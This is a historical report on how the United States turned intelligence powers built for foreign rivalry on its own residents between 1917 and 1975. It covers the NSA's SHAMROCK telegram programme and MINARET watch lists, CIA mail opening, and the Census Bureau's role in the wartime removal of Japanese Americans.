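# How democracies competing with authoritarian rivals turned their security powers on their own people, and what this means for AI

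## What it means for a democracy's security powers to turn inward

Democracies that compete with authoritarian states develop powers to intercept messages, keep registers of suspect people, question employees about their loyalty and run secret operations. Several have gone on to use such powers on their own residents, and the United States between 1917 and 1975 is the best-documented case. This history matters again because governments now buy artificial intelligence (AI) to compete with China and other rivals, and an AI system that can read a foreign ministry's messages can also read those of a country's own residents.

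One American case shows most of the pattern. In August 1945, as the war with Japan ended, the US Army asked three telegraph companies for copies of the foreign governments' messages that crossed their networks, which wartime censorship had supplied until then. The Church Committee (1975), the US Senate committee that investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976, explained in a public session that officials at first sorted the copies by hand and recognised foreign targets by codes in the headings. In the 1960s computers took over the sorting, and the search terms came to include the names of Americans who opposed the Vietnam War or campaigned for civil rights. By then the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and decodes foreign communications, ran the programme. The agencies that supplied the names hoped to learn whether foreign powers were behind the protests. According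 to the Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*, the NSA sent out about 2,000 reports from its lists of American names between 1969 and 1973, and the committee found no evidence of significant foreign support or control.

A democracy's security powers turn inward when its government uses against its own residents a capability it built or justified for use against a foreign rival. This definition covers all residents, not only citizens, because immigrants have often borne the worst of it. The turn can happen without anyone planning it. Tom Charles Huston, a White House aide who tried in 1970 to win intelligence agencies wider powers to spy at home, later told the Senate's Church Committee how attention moves from the young man with a bomb to the one with a picket sign, and then to the one with a bumper sticker for the opposing candidate. The committee's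 *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) includes his testimony and a general finding that programmes with limited aims, such as catching foreign spies, kept growing until they covered lawful political activity.

People lose privacy when a democracy turns its security powers inward, and several institutions that make the country a democracy are also at stake. Free speech and association suffer when going to a meeting puts a person in a government file. Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) informants joined the women's liberation movement, and one report listed every woman who attended its meetings. The FBI also investigated the NAACP, a Black civil rights organisation, for more than 25 years, though a report in the first year found that the group tended to keep away from Communists. Equal treatment also suffers, because officials rarely suspect all groups equally. In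 1970 the FBI ordered investigations of every Black Student Union, whether or not its members had taken part in disorder.

During the 1964 election, President Lyndon Johnson had the FBI check its files on the staff of his opponent, Barry Goldwater. He also received reports on that year's Democratic convention from the bureau's electronic surveillance. The Church Committee found political uses of intelligence in every administration from Franklin Roosevelt's to Richard Nixon's, under presidents of both parties.

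Courts and legislatures are supposed to stop governments from turning security powers on their own people, but secrecy prevents them from doing so. A court can act only on a case that somebody brings, and people who do not know their communications were intercepted do not bring one. When the Church Committee reported, no one had ever gone to court to challenge the NSA's programmes involving Americans. The government dropped one criminal prosecution in which the agency disclosed that it had intercepted communications. Congress also knew little about the agency. Snider, a former lawyer on the committee's staff, recalls in *Recollections of the Church Committee's Investigation of NSA* that the two Senate committees that funded the agency each had only one staff member cleared to know about it, and neither could think of anything it had done to cause concern. "They focus on foreign targets,"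 he was told. Members of Congress could also be watched themselves. The Army kept files on Senator Adlai Stevenson and Congressman Abner Mikva because they had attended peaceful meetings that its agents were monitoring.

### Which cases count

A case is relevant to this report if it meets four conditions. The country is a democracy, with competitive elections and courts that can rule against the government. Its rival is an authoritarian state. The government built or enlarged a capability for its contest with that rival, and then used it at home. These conditions are needed because police abuse and wartime repression have many causes, most of them unrelated to a foreign rival.

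The NSA's watch lists (lists of names that analysts use to pick out messages) meet all four. So does the opening of nearly a quarter of a million letters between 1953 and 1973 by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the foreign espionage service. A less obvious case also qualifies. The Bureau of Narcotics and Dangerous Drugs wanted to tap public telephones in New York that people were using to arrange drug deals, but concluded that it could not legally do so. It turned to the NSA, which from 1970 to 1973 monitored telephone links between the United States and South America instead. Because the network switched such calls through New York, the NSA gained access to conversations from cities all over the country. The equipment existed because of the Cold War but was used here for drug enforcement, which shows that a capability can turn inward for purposes its builders never considered.

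Other cases meet the test only in part:

- The FBI was a domestic agency from the beginning, and much of its work on Americans involved no turn at all. Its use against political groups of methods that it had practised on foreign spies does fit.
- Loyalty screening, the official investigation of a person's beliefs and associations as a condition of a job or of freedom, never pointed abroad. The government justified it by the need to find a rival's agents among its own employees, and the question is how far it strayed from them.
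- The incarceration of 120,000 Japanese Americans during the Second World War had an authoritarian rival behind it beyond any doubt. The officials who organised it drew partly on census data, however, and the census is far older than the rivalry.
- In the First World War the government prosecuted hundreds of Americans for antiwar statements. Imperial Germany had an elected parliament with limited powers, so it is a doubtful example of an authoritarian rival, and the tool was criminal law. In the Palmer Raids of 1920, when the Justice Department seized thousands of "radical" foreigners for deportation, the feared power was Bolshevik Russia and the tool was immigration law.

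Two famous episodes fall outside this definition. Congress made criticism of the government a crime in 1798 because it feared French subversion, but the United States then had almost no security apparatus to turn inward. Abraham Lincoln suspended habeas corpus, the right to have a judge review one's detention, in response to a rebellion rather than to a foreign rival.

The Church Committee also distinguished the covert programmes it had investigated from the open measures of past wars, whose victims knew what the government was doing to them and could go to court. The difference matters because a covert programme can continue until somebody exposes it. But access to the courts did not always protect people. Japanese Americans challenged their removal from the West Coast, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1944.

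### Agencies, warrants and the label "foreign intelligence"

Three agencies recur in the American record, and each worked under different rules. The FBI, part of the Department of Justice, investigates federal crimes, hunts foreign spies inside the country and can make arrests. Congress created the CIA in 1947 to gather intelligence about foreign countries, and the founding statute denies it police powers and any role in internal security. President Harry Truman created the NSA in 1952 by a Top Secret directive, and it answers to the Secretary of Defense. In 1976 it still had no founding statute. Its chief lawyer told the Church Committee that no existing law controlled, limited or defined its interception work.

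The NSA's lack of a statute had practical effects. The CIA helped with the drug monitoring for a few months, then withdrew in February 1973 after deciding that the work was law enforcement, which its charter forbids. The NSA, which had no such charter to consult, continued until June, when it decided that the work might be outside its mission.

Presidents filled the gap with executive orders and directives. An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the departments and agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, though it cannot override a statute or the Constitution, and a later president can cancel it. Most executive orders are public, but the directives behind the NSA were secret. Several of Americans' protections against the agency were only its own internal policy, including one that barred it from intercepting messages that began and ended inside the United States.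 The agency could change these policies itself, and the public would not necessarily find out.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution is the main legal protection against government searches. It forbids unreasonable searches and seizures and allows warrants only on "probable cause". A warrant is a judge's prior permission for a search or interception, given for stated reasons. Police who want to listen to a suspect's telephone in a criminal investigation must ordinarily get a warrant first. These rules work because a criminal investigation can lead to a trial, so a defendant can ask how police obtained the evidence and seek to have it thrown out.

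Foreign intelligence, meaning information about foreign powers, has looser rules for understandable reasons. It informs decisions about war and diplomacy, so there is usually no trial. The Fourth Amendment does not protect foreign governments. The Constitution makes the president responsible for defence, and interceptions generally stop working once they become public. The NSA's chief lawyer went further, arguing that the amendment did not restrict the agency's interception even of Americans' international messages if the sole purpose was foreign intelligence. The courts had left room for this view. In 1972 the Supreme Court required a warrant for wiretaps on domestic groups that the government considered a threat, but did not decide the rule for foreign powers and their agents. Two years later a federal appeals court ruled that the communications law of 1934 did not forbid surveillance solely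 for foreign intelligence.

This makes the label "foreign intelligence" very valuable to an agency, and its meaning can be stretched. The Church Committee called it an ambiguous term whose meaning shifted with the needs of policymakers, including their worries about the economy, a coming election or unrest at home. In the late 1960s, officials asked for "foreign intelligence" on American activists. Describing the request that way made the looser rules seem to apply to people whom the stricter rules were meant to protect.

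Even an agency that reads the term strictly will collect residents' messages. The committee compared the NSA's method to a vacuum cleaner, because the agency picked up everything on a communications link and searched it afterwards. Obtaining residents' communications while officially targeting someone else is known as incidental collection. Two lawyers who appeared before the committee disagreed about what should happen to those messages. Attorney General Edward Levi thought the agency could pass on foreign intelligence from them without a warrant. Philip Heymann, a law professor, wanted a warrant first. Levi's position fits the purpose of the collection, since a message about a foreign threat is just as useful when an American sent or received it. Heymann's is better when the agency has strayed from that purpose, as it had with the protesters, because someone outside the agency could notice.

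### Early warnings

Americans worried about this long before they had intelligence agencies. In 1795 James Madison, then a leader in the House of Representatives, wrote the pamphlet *Political Observations* during a dispute over British seizures of American ships and British dominance of American trade. The Scholar's Stage's *James Madison on War and Liberty* restores this context to a much-quoted passage, in which Madison called war perhaps the most dreaded enemy of public liberty because it carries the germ of all the others. The causes he described could lead to tyranny without anyone intending it. War produces armies, armies produce debts and taxes, and all three are "known instruments for bringing the many under the domination of the few". War also gives the executive more discretion and more offices and honours to hand out.

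*How Has War Shaped American Democracy?* (Evangelista and Crawford, 2025) summarises work by the political scientist Stephen Rockwell, whose view it calls contrarian. Rockwell points out that the United States fought almost continually through the nineteenth century without the fatal blow to liberty that Madison expected. Many of those wars were campaigns against Indigenous peoples, so the liberty that survived them was far from universal.

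Two attorneys general later applied this worry to police work. In 1924, Harlan Fiske Stone tried to limit federal investigators to investigating illegal conduct, not opinions. He warned that a secret police could threaten free government because people do not always notice its abuses quickly. In 1940, Robert Jackson objected to the word "subversive". He argued that the law has no standard for subversion comparable to its definitions of murder and larceny, so those in office are apt to see it in anyone who wants to replace them.

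*The Garrison State*, by the political scientist Harold Lasswell (1941), gives the bleakest picture. It describes a possible world in which "specialists on violence", meaning soldiers, have become the most powerful group in society and have learned the skills of managers and publicists. Plebiscites that invite only unanimous assent would replace elections, a ceremonial assembly would replace the legislature, and rulers would use war scares to keep people willing to go without consumer goods. Lasswell insisted that this was "no dogmatic forecast" and offered it to help scholars decide which research was urgent. He also distinguished it from the emergency powers that democracies take in wartime, which lack the permanence and public acceptance of a garrison state. Aaron Friedberg, a political scientist cited by Evangelista and Crawford, has answered that the United States was spared that fate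 by its attachment to private industry and low taxes and its reliance on nuclear weapons instead of mass armies. The watch lists fell short of a garrison state, and elections and legislatures carried on as usual while they operated.

Supporters of the Cold War used the same fear to argue for fighting it. According to The National Interest's *Foreign War Has Not Made America a Garrison State* (2021), Truman's planners presented containing the Soviet Union as the way to avoid a regimented America, alone and permanently armed against a hostile Eurasia. In their view, the choice was between some harm to liberty now and much more later.

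George Kennan, an American diplomat in Moscow whose analysis helped to shape containment, ended a long telegram to Washington in February 1946 by warning that the greatest risk in coping with Soviet communism was that Americans would let themselves "become like those with whom we are coping". Earlier in the telegram he had listed the kinds of Western organisation through which he expected Moscow to work, including labour unions, youth leagues, women's organisations, racial and religious societies and liberal magazines. He had also said that ordinary Communist Party members were innocent of any conspiracy with a foreign state. It was easy to forget this caveat, and anyone who did could use the list to justify investigating almost any association in the country. In the mid-1960s the FBI told its field offices to investigate every "free university", on the ground that some had come under subversive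 influence.

American officials turned their security powers inward mainly through interception, registers and detention, loyalty screening, and covert action (secret measures to disrupt or discredit a target). Interception began with the most clearly foreign purpose of the four.

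## Intercepting messages: from foreign telegrams to lists of American names

After the Second World War, American commanders were convinced, with good reason, that reading other countries' messages had saved lives. Allen (1975), in *Statement of Lt General Lew Allen, Jr., Director National Security Agency*, cited an admiral who thought codebreaking was worth a second fleet in the Pacific and a general who thought it had shortened the war in Europe by at least a year. The end of the war threatened to cut off one of the Army's sources, the foreign telegrams that wartime censors had been passing on.

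### Three telegraph companies

On 18 August 1945, days after Japan agreed to surrender, the Army sent two men to New York to persuade telegraph companies to keep supplying it with telegrams. The Church Committee reconstructed their visit from the Army's letters. An official at ITT "very definitely and finally refused". A vice president of Western Union agreed to cooperate unless the Attorney General ruled the arrangement illegal. The two men then returned to ITT and suggested to a vice president that his company would not want to be the only one refusing. ITT's president agreed the same day, on condition that the Attorney General found the plan lawful. RCA's president was also willing, but wanted to hear from the Attorney General first.

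The companies' lawyers all advised against handing over the messages. The Communications Act of 1934 forbade anyone who handled a message to disclose it, and the wartime exception was about to lapse. The Army's men reported that the executives feared that a civil court would reject the favourable opinions written by Army and Navy lawyers, and that the communications workers' union, which often reported small breaches of the rules, would expose a large one. The executives went ahead anyway. ITT and Western Union had started by 1 September and RCA by 9 October. The committee never found a document in which the Attorney General, Tom Clark, gave the assurance the executives had asked for. In March 1946 an Army official was still writing that two of the companies had put themselves in "precarious positions".

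The companies later received firmer assurances, but only by word of mouth. On 16 December 1947 the Secretary of Defense, James Forrestal, told ITT and RCA that he spoke for President Truman, that the country needed their help and that they would not be prosecuted, but warned that he could not bind his successors. In June 1948 his office tried to make the arrangement legal by asking Congress to let agencies chosen by the president obtain foreign governments' messages. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the change in a closed session, but some members objected, and Forrestal's representative told the chairman that the department did not want "an airing of the whole matter" on the Senate floor. The bill went no further. Forrestal's successor repeated the assurances in 1949, and the companies apparently never asked for them again. Louis Tordella, the NSA's deputy director from 1958 to 1974,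 believed that no president after Truman knew of the programme.

The failed bill would have covered the programme as its founders conceived it, which was to obtain foreign governments' telegrams, especially those in cipher. It would not have covered the collection of Americans' telegrams. Passing the bill would have required a public debate, and the department preferred to carry on without a law.

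The committee's volumes give different dates for the start of the programme, code-named SHAMROCK. The general report on Americans' rights gives 1947, while the detailed chapter on the NSA gives August 1945. The earlier date is better, because the companies were handing over telegrams by the autumn of 1945. The later date probably reflects what investigators knew before they learned of the Army's letters from 1945. They had seen papers about Forrestal's meeting by September 1975, but the letters were in a file that a junior NSA employee had kept. The Defense Department told the committee about the file only on 25 March 1976, as the NSA chapter was about to go to press.

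### From paper tape to magnetic tape

What each company handed over depended largely on who sorted the messages. An RCA official rejected the Army's idea of tapping the company's lines because he thought it unworkable. He also rejected a plan for RCA's employees to pick out the foreign messages, because he did not want them involved. Instead he supplied paper tapes of every international message, which Army staff sorted on the company's premises. ITT also gave the government access to everything. Western Union wanted its own people to handle the messages, so they picked out the foreign targets' traffic and filmed only that. From 1959, however, the government copied every Western Union telegram to one country. The government therefore had access to the telegrams of Americans who used RCA or ITT, but not to those of most Americans who used Western Union.

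For almost twenty years, the quantity of paper made Americans' telegrams hard to search. A former NSA official remembered "miles and miles and miles of punched tape", and several witnesses thought nobody could have selected messages by content. RCA then began storing its traffic on magnetic tape, and by 1964 the NSA's computers could check every RCA telegram against a list of words or names. ITT switched to magnetic tape at about the same time. The NSA could now search Americans' telegrams easily, and it needed no new agreement with the companies, new law or court permission to do so. In the programme's last two or three years, NSA analysts read about 150,000 telegrams a month.

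Very few people knew enough to object. Below the NSA's director and his deputy, one manager ran SHAMROCK, and only two people held that job between 1952 and 1975. The couriers who collected the tapes did not know what information the agency took from them. From 1966 the NSA copied the tapes in a lower Manhattan office that the CIA rented while posing as a television tape company. In Washington, RCA's and ITT's staff thought they were helping the FBI. The companies took no payment, never asked whether the government was reading their American customers' telegrams, and never heard that it was. According to the NSA's papers, executives at Western Union International found the agency's microfilm machine in their own transmission room in 1968 and asked the courier why it was there. He said he was from the Department of Defense and did not know. The agency kept receiving copies of telegrams to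 one country until 1972.

### Opening letters

The NSA's instructions from 1958 excluded "unencrypted written communications", a phrase that, read literally, would cover an ordinary telegram. The agency maintained that it meant only mail, and the committee thought this possible because the CIA already handled mail opening.

Letters had the clearest legal protection, since the Supreme Court had held in 1878 that the government needs a warrant to open first-class mail. According to the committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans*, the CIA nevertheless opened nearly a quarter of a million letters and used them to build a computer index of nearly one and a half million names, about six for every letter. The FBI opened at least 130,000 letters in eight American cities between 1940 and 1966. SHAMROCK was far larger than either programme, but the CIA's index shows that even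 a modest volume of mail could produce a very long list of people.

### How Americans came onto the watch lists

Most of the names on the NSA's watch lists had always been foreign, but in the early 1960s other agencies began to ask about a few Americans. The FBI wanted to know which people and firms were dealing with Cuba, and in May 1962 one of its officials proposed sending the NSA a list of everyone in whom the bureau had "an investigative or an intelligence interest". The Secret Service supplied the names of the president and others it protected so that analysts would notice threats against them. These requests were occasional and had fairly clear purposes.

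On 20 October 1967, the day before a large demonstration against the Vietnam War, General William Yarborough, the Army's intelligence chief, sent the NSA a much broader request. In a cable reproduced in the Church Committee's hearings volume *The National Security Agency and Fourth Amendment Rights* (1976), he asked for signs that foreign governments controlled or influenced American "peace" and "Black Power" groups, or were trying to. He also wanted the names of Americans in contact with foreign agents, and any advice or instructions those agents gave. The next day, the NSA's director promised a continuing effort. One senior NSA official later called the request unprecedented.

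A government at war has good reason to ask whether its enemy is directing protests at home, but the search for an answer has no obvious end. Analysts can look for foreign influence on a group only by reading its messages, and if they find none, the next message might still contain some. The intercepts were also likely to give a misleading answer. Allen told the Church Committee that they did show foreign influence and support, but he conceded that his agency's view was biased because it saw only the messages that Americans exchanged with people abroad. Any group with friends overseas would look foreign-influenced in such a sample. The CIA, which could compare the messages with other evidence, concluded that foreign control was very small.

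Between 1967 and 1973 the agencies put about 1,200 American names on the lists concerned with protest, terrorism and the safety of officials. The FBI supplied most of them, as the Church Committee's count shows:

| Agency | American names | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | about 950 | Leads on the "New Left" and on "racial extremists" |
| Secret Service | about 180 | Warning of threats and demonstrations near officials |
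| NSA itself | 50–75 | Better matches for names already on the lists |
| CIA | about 30 | Foreign connections of alleged radicals |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | 20 | Travel to North Vietnam |

Three of the armed services' investigative offices added a few more names to the lists. At their height in early 1973, the lists held 600 American names and 6,000 foreign ones, so the NSA could fairly describe them as mainly foreign.

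Agencies listed people for looser reasons as the lists grew. After Yarborough's cable, the Secret Service began to submit the names of civil rights and antiwar activists whom it did not consider a direct threat, reasoning that they might join demonstrations that could endanger officials. By that logic, almost any active opponent of the government would qualify. The CIA, which was compiling files on antiwar activists for its programme Operation CHAOS, asked about Americans in "radical related media activities" if they had some foreign connection, and attending a conference abroad was enough.

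Each listed name also led the NSA to messages from people who were on no list. If the NSA listed an organisation, its analysts might read the messages of every member, and if it listed a person, they might read any message that mentioned them. They picked up a message that mentioned a senator's wife, a correspondent's report from Southeast Asia to his magazine in New York, and a war supporter's invitation to speakers for a rally. They also picked up a message in which a moderate antiwar activist asked a popular singer abroad to perform at a peace concert or give money to it. The Defense Intelligence Agency had asked about the funding of antiwar groups, so by the rules of the time the analysts had done their job correctly.

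The NSA did not check whether the other agencies had good reasons for the names they sent. Allen wrote to the FBI in September 1973 that his agency had no means of verifying them and relied on the bureau to do so. NSA staff rejected some names from the Justice Department because the requests looked too much like police work, but nobody recorded these refusals. The United States Intelligence Board, the committee of agencies that normally approved the NSA's tasks, never discussed putting Americans on such a list.

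### MINARET

On 1 July 1969 the NSA gave the protest lists a charter and a code name, MINARET. The charter's first category was information about foreigners who were trying to influence or control Americans likely to cause disorder, which was close to Yarborough's question. The second was information about Americans whose own activities might lead to disorder at home or "otherwise subvert the national security", whether or not any foreigner was involved. In less than two years the inquiry had expanded, on paper, from foreign control of protest to protest in general.

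The charter also required agencies to submit names in writing, whereas before 1969 they had sometimes done so by telephone or in person. But an "equally important aspect" of the project, in the charter's words, was to restrict the knowledge that the NSA was collecting such information. Staff had to mark every report Top Secret and "Background Use Only", leave off the serial number that normally placed a report in the NSA's files, and omit any sign that it came from the NSA. They had previously taken these precautions only with messages between two Americans, but now took them with any message to, from or about an American. Some agencies also had to destroy the reports or return them within two weeks, which the NSA did not demand even for its most sensitive foreign intelligence.

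The NSA defended these rules as protecting its sources and Americans' privacy, and Allen added that they kept intelligence away from the police and prosecutors. These reasons are plausible, since careless handling could have exposed both the agency's methods and the people in the messages. The Church Committee accepted that some of them played a part, but concluded that the agency was also hiding its involvement in work beyond its normal mission. The contents of the messages support that conclusion, since most were personal and harmless. Benson Buffham, the NSA's deputy director, testified that he considered intercepting messages between Americans to be outside the agency's mission. Without serial numbers, the reports could not appear in any official study, so later officials were unlikely to find and question them.

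The secrecy restrictions also "significantly diminished" the reports' value, in Allen's judgement. An FBI official, Raymond Wannall, testified that the bureau got very little good material from the names it had sent. Allen did credit the lists with helping to prevent a major terrorist act in the United States. He had also planned to credit them with foiling an assassination attempt abroad, but withdrew the claim when a check could not confirm that a listed name had led analysts to the message. The details of the terrorist case stayed secret, so outsiders could not judge whether a warrant for a few names would have produced the same result.

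### Drugs and the drift into policing

In April 1970 the Bureau of Narcotics and Dangerous Drugs asked the NSA for all the intercepted information it had on the illegal drug trade. President Nixon had made drugs a priority, and the trade crossed borders, so the NSA classed the work as foreign intelligence. The NSA began the work in June, 14 months before the Intelligence Board approved it. By early 1973 the bureau had supplied more than 3,000 foreign names and 450 American ones, with up to 250 of the American names active at one time. The Church Committee counted about 1,900 drug reports to the bureau and the CIA. Allen gave 2,000 for drugs and 1,900 for everything else, roughly the reverse of the committee's figures. By either count, the drug list produced about as many reports as all the lists concerned with protest, terrorism and the protection of officials combined.

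The drug request was the one case in which the NSA began listening to a link specifically to find people on a list. From September 1970 it monitored telephone circuits between the United States and South America, eventually 19 of them. The agency did not trust the young military operators at its East Coast station with the Americans' names, so in October 1972 it asked the CIA for experienced staff who could have the full list. A presidential commission under Vice President Nelson Rockefeller later reported that the CIA had told its staff to collect nothing on American traffickers. But the Church Committee found a CIA memorandum from November 1972 recording that the CIA was working from the Americans' names and telephone numbers.

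The receiving agencies had instructions not to use the reports as evidence, since a trial might reveal how the government had obtained them. The police could therefore use intercepted communications without a hearing at which a defendant could challenge the interception and a judge could examine it. In 1973, after both agencies had stopped the work because they thought it was too close to law enforcement, the NSA destroyed its drug reports and related papers, although it normally kept records for at least five years. It kept listening to some of the same circuits for foreign intelligence until July 1975.

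The drug monitoring also gives the best measure of how many calls the NSA intercepted for each one it used. Staff at the East Coast station sent headquarters fewer than 10 per cent of the calls they intercepted, and headquarters passed on fewer than 10 per cent of those. Fewer than 10 of every 1,000 intercepted calls therefore led to a report.

The number of calls is unknown, but if only half of the 1,900 reports came from this station, and each report drew on one call, the station intercepted roughly 95,000 calls or more. The staff discarded nearly everything, but the committee found that they had reviewed many personal and business calls in the process, and the callers never learned of it.

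### The argument that collection was "incidental"

On 1 October 1973 Attorney General Elliot Richardson told Allen that the watch lists raised serious legal questions because of the Supreme Court's 1972 Keith ruling on wiretaps of domestic groups. He asked the NSA to stop sending such reports to the FBI and the Secret Service, but let it keep sharing relevant information it obtained "in the routine pursuit" of foreign intelligence. Allen replied three days later that this described what the agency was already doing.

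He argued that the NSA chose which links to monitor, such as those to and from Hanoi, because foreigners of interest used them. Americans' messages travelled on the same links, so the agency could not avoid picking them up. Checking those messages against a list did not involve intercepting any more, because the agency already had them. By this reasoning, the messages about listed Americans were "by-products" or, in another agency phrase, "an incidental and unintended act".

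The Church Committee agreed with part of this. Its investigators confirmed that, apart from the drug telephone circuits, the NSA had been monitoring the links for foreign intelligence anyway. But an analyst who searches for a person's name is trying to find that person's messages, and the committee called the resulting interceptions intentional. "Incidental" describes how the messages reached the NSA's tapes, but not how analysts came to read them. The agency argued as if privacy were at stake only when messages were collected, although the person whose letter or call it is probably cares more about who reads it.

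The FBI made a similar argument. Its director, Clarence Kelley, wrote in September 1973 that the Keith ruling did not apply because the NSA was not conducting electronic surveillance of particular people on the bureau's behalf. The committee found this hard to defend, since the FBI had supplied the names, more than 600 of which were then current. The NSA would not judge whether the names were justified, and the FBI denied that anyone was watching the people named. As a result, nobody asked, as a judge would before granting a warrant, whether the government had good enough reason to read each person's messages.

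Philip Heymann, the law professor who wanted warrants for such material, suggested to the Church Committee that it judge the practice stage by stage. He did not think a machine searched anyone in a troubling sense when it picked out, from a million messages, the hundred thousand containing a particular word. He thought the search began when a person read those messages and could see who had sent and received them. A court or Congress should then weigh the private messages that officials read against the value of the foreign ones. He thought the whole operation would be unconstitutional if 95 per cent of the traffic belonged to loyal Americans and the rest concerned the price of grain. He also wanted the agency to report regularly how many messages it read and discarded, and how many it kept.

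Heymann had in mind numbers like the East Coast figures, but they do not settle the question alone. Stopping a drug shipment matters more than learning the price of grain, and some of the discarded calls must have been between foreigners. The protest reports are easier to judge. Heymann would have let the NSA pass on evidence of a crime that it came across while properly reading foreign traffic, but he would have made it destroy political or economic information about innocent citizens, which would have included the peace concert message. The NSA had not come across the drug calls by chance, so on his reasoning it needed warrants for the Americans it was targeting.

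After 1973 the NSA no longer accepted Americans' names from other agencies, but it still reviewed many Americans' international messages because its other search terms picked them up. It usually deleted the names before passing anything on, but only an internal rule required this. Congress did not require judges' approval for any such work until 1978, and then only for part of it. The agency also used material it had obtained incidentally for other purposes. From 1952 until October 1974 one of its units kept files on Americans, about 75,000 of them by the end. Perhaps the most common reason for opening a file was that an intercepted message had mentioned the person's name. The NSA's security office consulted these files when it investigated job applicants and people who needed clearance to see the agency's reports.

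## Registers and detention: the census, internment and arrest lists

The CIA's mail index and the NSA's files on Americans grew one name at a time, as officials took an interest in someone or came across a name in a message. A census covers everyone from the start. People answer its questions because the law requires them to and because the government promises not to use the answers against them. In 1942 the US Army used census figures to plan the removal of everyone of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast.

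### The repeal of census confidentiality

Before the 1910 census, President William Howard Taft proclaimed that nobody could be harmed by answering it. During the First World War, officials decided that the proclamation did not have the force of law and used individual returns to prosecute men who had not registered for the draft. Congress wrote the promise into law in 1929. The law let only sworn census employees see a person's return, and it barred anyone from using the information "to the detriment" of the person who had given it.

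The historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer have used government archives to reconstruct how that law's protections ended. Their account in *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data* (2009) begins in autumn 1939, just after war broke out in Europe, when the Justice Department drafted an amendment to open individual census returns to the FBI and to Army and Navy intelligence. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, complained that the Census Bureau had flatly refused many requests for information about people under investigation, including one in a case involving a Japanese American. William Lane Austin, the census director, led the opposition to the amendment. The administration dropped it early in 1940 because it might discourage people from answering that year's census and would look bad in a presidential election year. Once the count was finished and Franklin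 Roosevelt had been re-elected, neither reason applied, and early in 1941 the administration forced Austin to retire.

His successor, J. C. Capt, had handled political appointments for the 1940 census. Within days of taking over, he was working on a new version of the amendment, which would have let officials use individual returns for the national defence programme. The Senate passed it in August 1941, but a suspicious House committee did not act on it. On 11 December, four days after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, Capt proposed that the president bypass the law by executive order. That failed too, and the budget director kept the repeal of census confidentiality out of the administration's Second War Powers Bill. Capt then arranged for the House Judiciary Committee to receive it as an amendment on 4 February 1942. According to *Discussion*, an earlier article by Anderson and Seltzer, the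 *New York Times* reported at once that officials wanted the data to help find Japanese and other enemy aliens who had evaded removal from the coast.

Roosevelt signed the act on 27 March. Its Section 1402 let the Secretary of Commerce give any record in his department to any agency whose head asked for it in writing "for use in connection with the conduct of the war". The section lapsed at the end of March 1947. Pearl Harbor probably did more than Capt to get the section through Congress, since the House had resisted him until then. But Capt, whose job was to keep the returns secret, had run the campaign for it and had a text ready when the war came.

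### What the Census Bureau handed over

Most of what the Army used for the removal was tables without names, which the Census Bureau had supplied before Section 1402 took effect, so the repeal did not make the removal possible. On 14 November 1941, three weeks before Pearl Harbor, John Franklin Carter, a journalist who ran an informal intelligence service for Roosevelt, sent a note asking for the 1940 census figures on people of Japanese descent "right down to counties" (Anderson and Seltzer 2023, *Before Pearl Harbor*). After the attack, the bureau made a duplicate set of punched cards for everyone it had counted as Japanese, and the Army had it run special tabulations from them.

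Capt sent Calvert Dedrick, one of his senior statisticians, to the Army's headquarters in San Francisco, where he arrived on 27 February. In a telegram on 21 March, Capt told him not to let "old Bureau habits, precedents, and practices" hamper him and said the bureau should get public recognition for its work. The bureau's tables gave figures for single city blocks, and Tom Clark, who represented the Justice Department on the West Coast and later became Attorney General, remembered a census official showing him how many Japanese Americans lived on each one. The Army's report on the removal called the 1940 census its most important single source of information before the removal began.

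Whether this broke the law is still open to argument, and no court ever decided the point. Okamura's *The Myth of Census Confidentiality*, a statement to the commission Congress set up to examine the removal, reproduces a defence by Vincent Barabba, the census director in 1980. Barabba held that the 1929 law protected identifiable individuals and did not cover statistics about groups, however others used them. Okamura replied that the law forbade any use to the respondents' detriment, and that imprisonment was plainly a detriment. Okamura's reading is closer to the statute's wording, but Barabba's is closer to how statisticians had traditionally thought about confidentiality. Anderson and Seltzer have since proposed a category for such tables, "meso data", which covers figures for areas so small that officials can find a vulnerable group without knowing anyone's name.

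There is also firm evidence that the bureau disclosed names, but only for the Washington, D.C., area. For decades it denied having disclosed any, and its publicity for the 1980 census cited its refusal to give the War Department names in 1942 as proof that people could trust it. Anderson and Seltzer then found memos in the Commerce Department's files. Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II* reported in 2007 that the Treasury Secretary, Henry Morgenthau, asked on 4 August 1943 for the names and locations of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the area, and that the bureau delivered them within seven days. The Secret Service, then part of the Treasury, gave the president's safety as the reason. Seventeen months earlier, a man on a train to one of the camps had told another passenger that they should have the "guts" to kill Roosevelt, but he had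 since been in hospital with schizophrenia.

Seltzer took the speed of the reply as a sign that the bureau had done this before. Perhaps it had, but so few people of Japanese ancestry lived in Washington that clerks could have compiled the list quickly anyway. The researchers found no record of similar requests for Japanese Americans elsewhere, and the Army hardly needed names on the West Coast because it could post an order in a district requiring everyone of Japanese ancestry to report.

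### Executive Order 9066

When the war began, the government already had a narrower system of detention. The FBI had drawn up lists of foreign residents to arrest, in three categories. Category A covered leaders of cultural or assistance organisations, B covered people the bureau thought slightly less suspicious, and C covered members of ethnic groups and donors to them, Japanese-language teachers and Buddhist clergy. By 10 December 1941 the bureau had arrested 1,291 Japanese, 857 Germans and 147 Italians under a 1798 law on enemy aliens. Attorney General Francis Biddle insisted on probable cause for arresting any citizen.

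These arrests were internment in the strict sense, meaning the detention of enemy nationals under a statute. *Words Do Matter*, an essay on the terms historians use, estimates that perhaps 8,000 Japanese nationals were interned and says they received a semblance of due process, though many suffered injustice. The removal that followed was different because it was not based on individual grounds and most of the people affected were American citizens. Historians now tend to call it incarceration.

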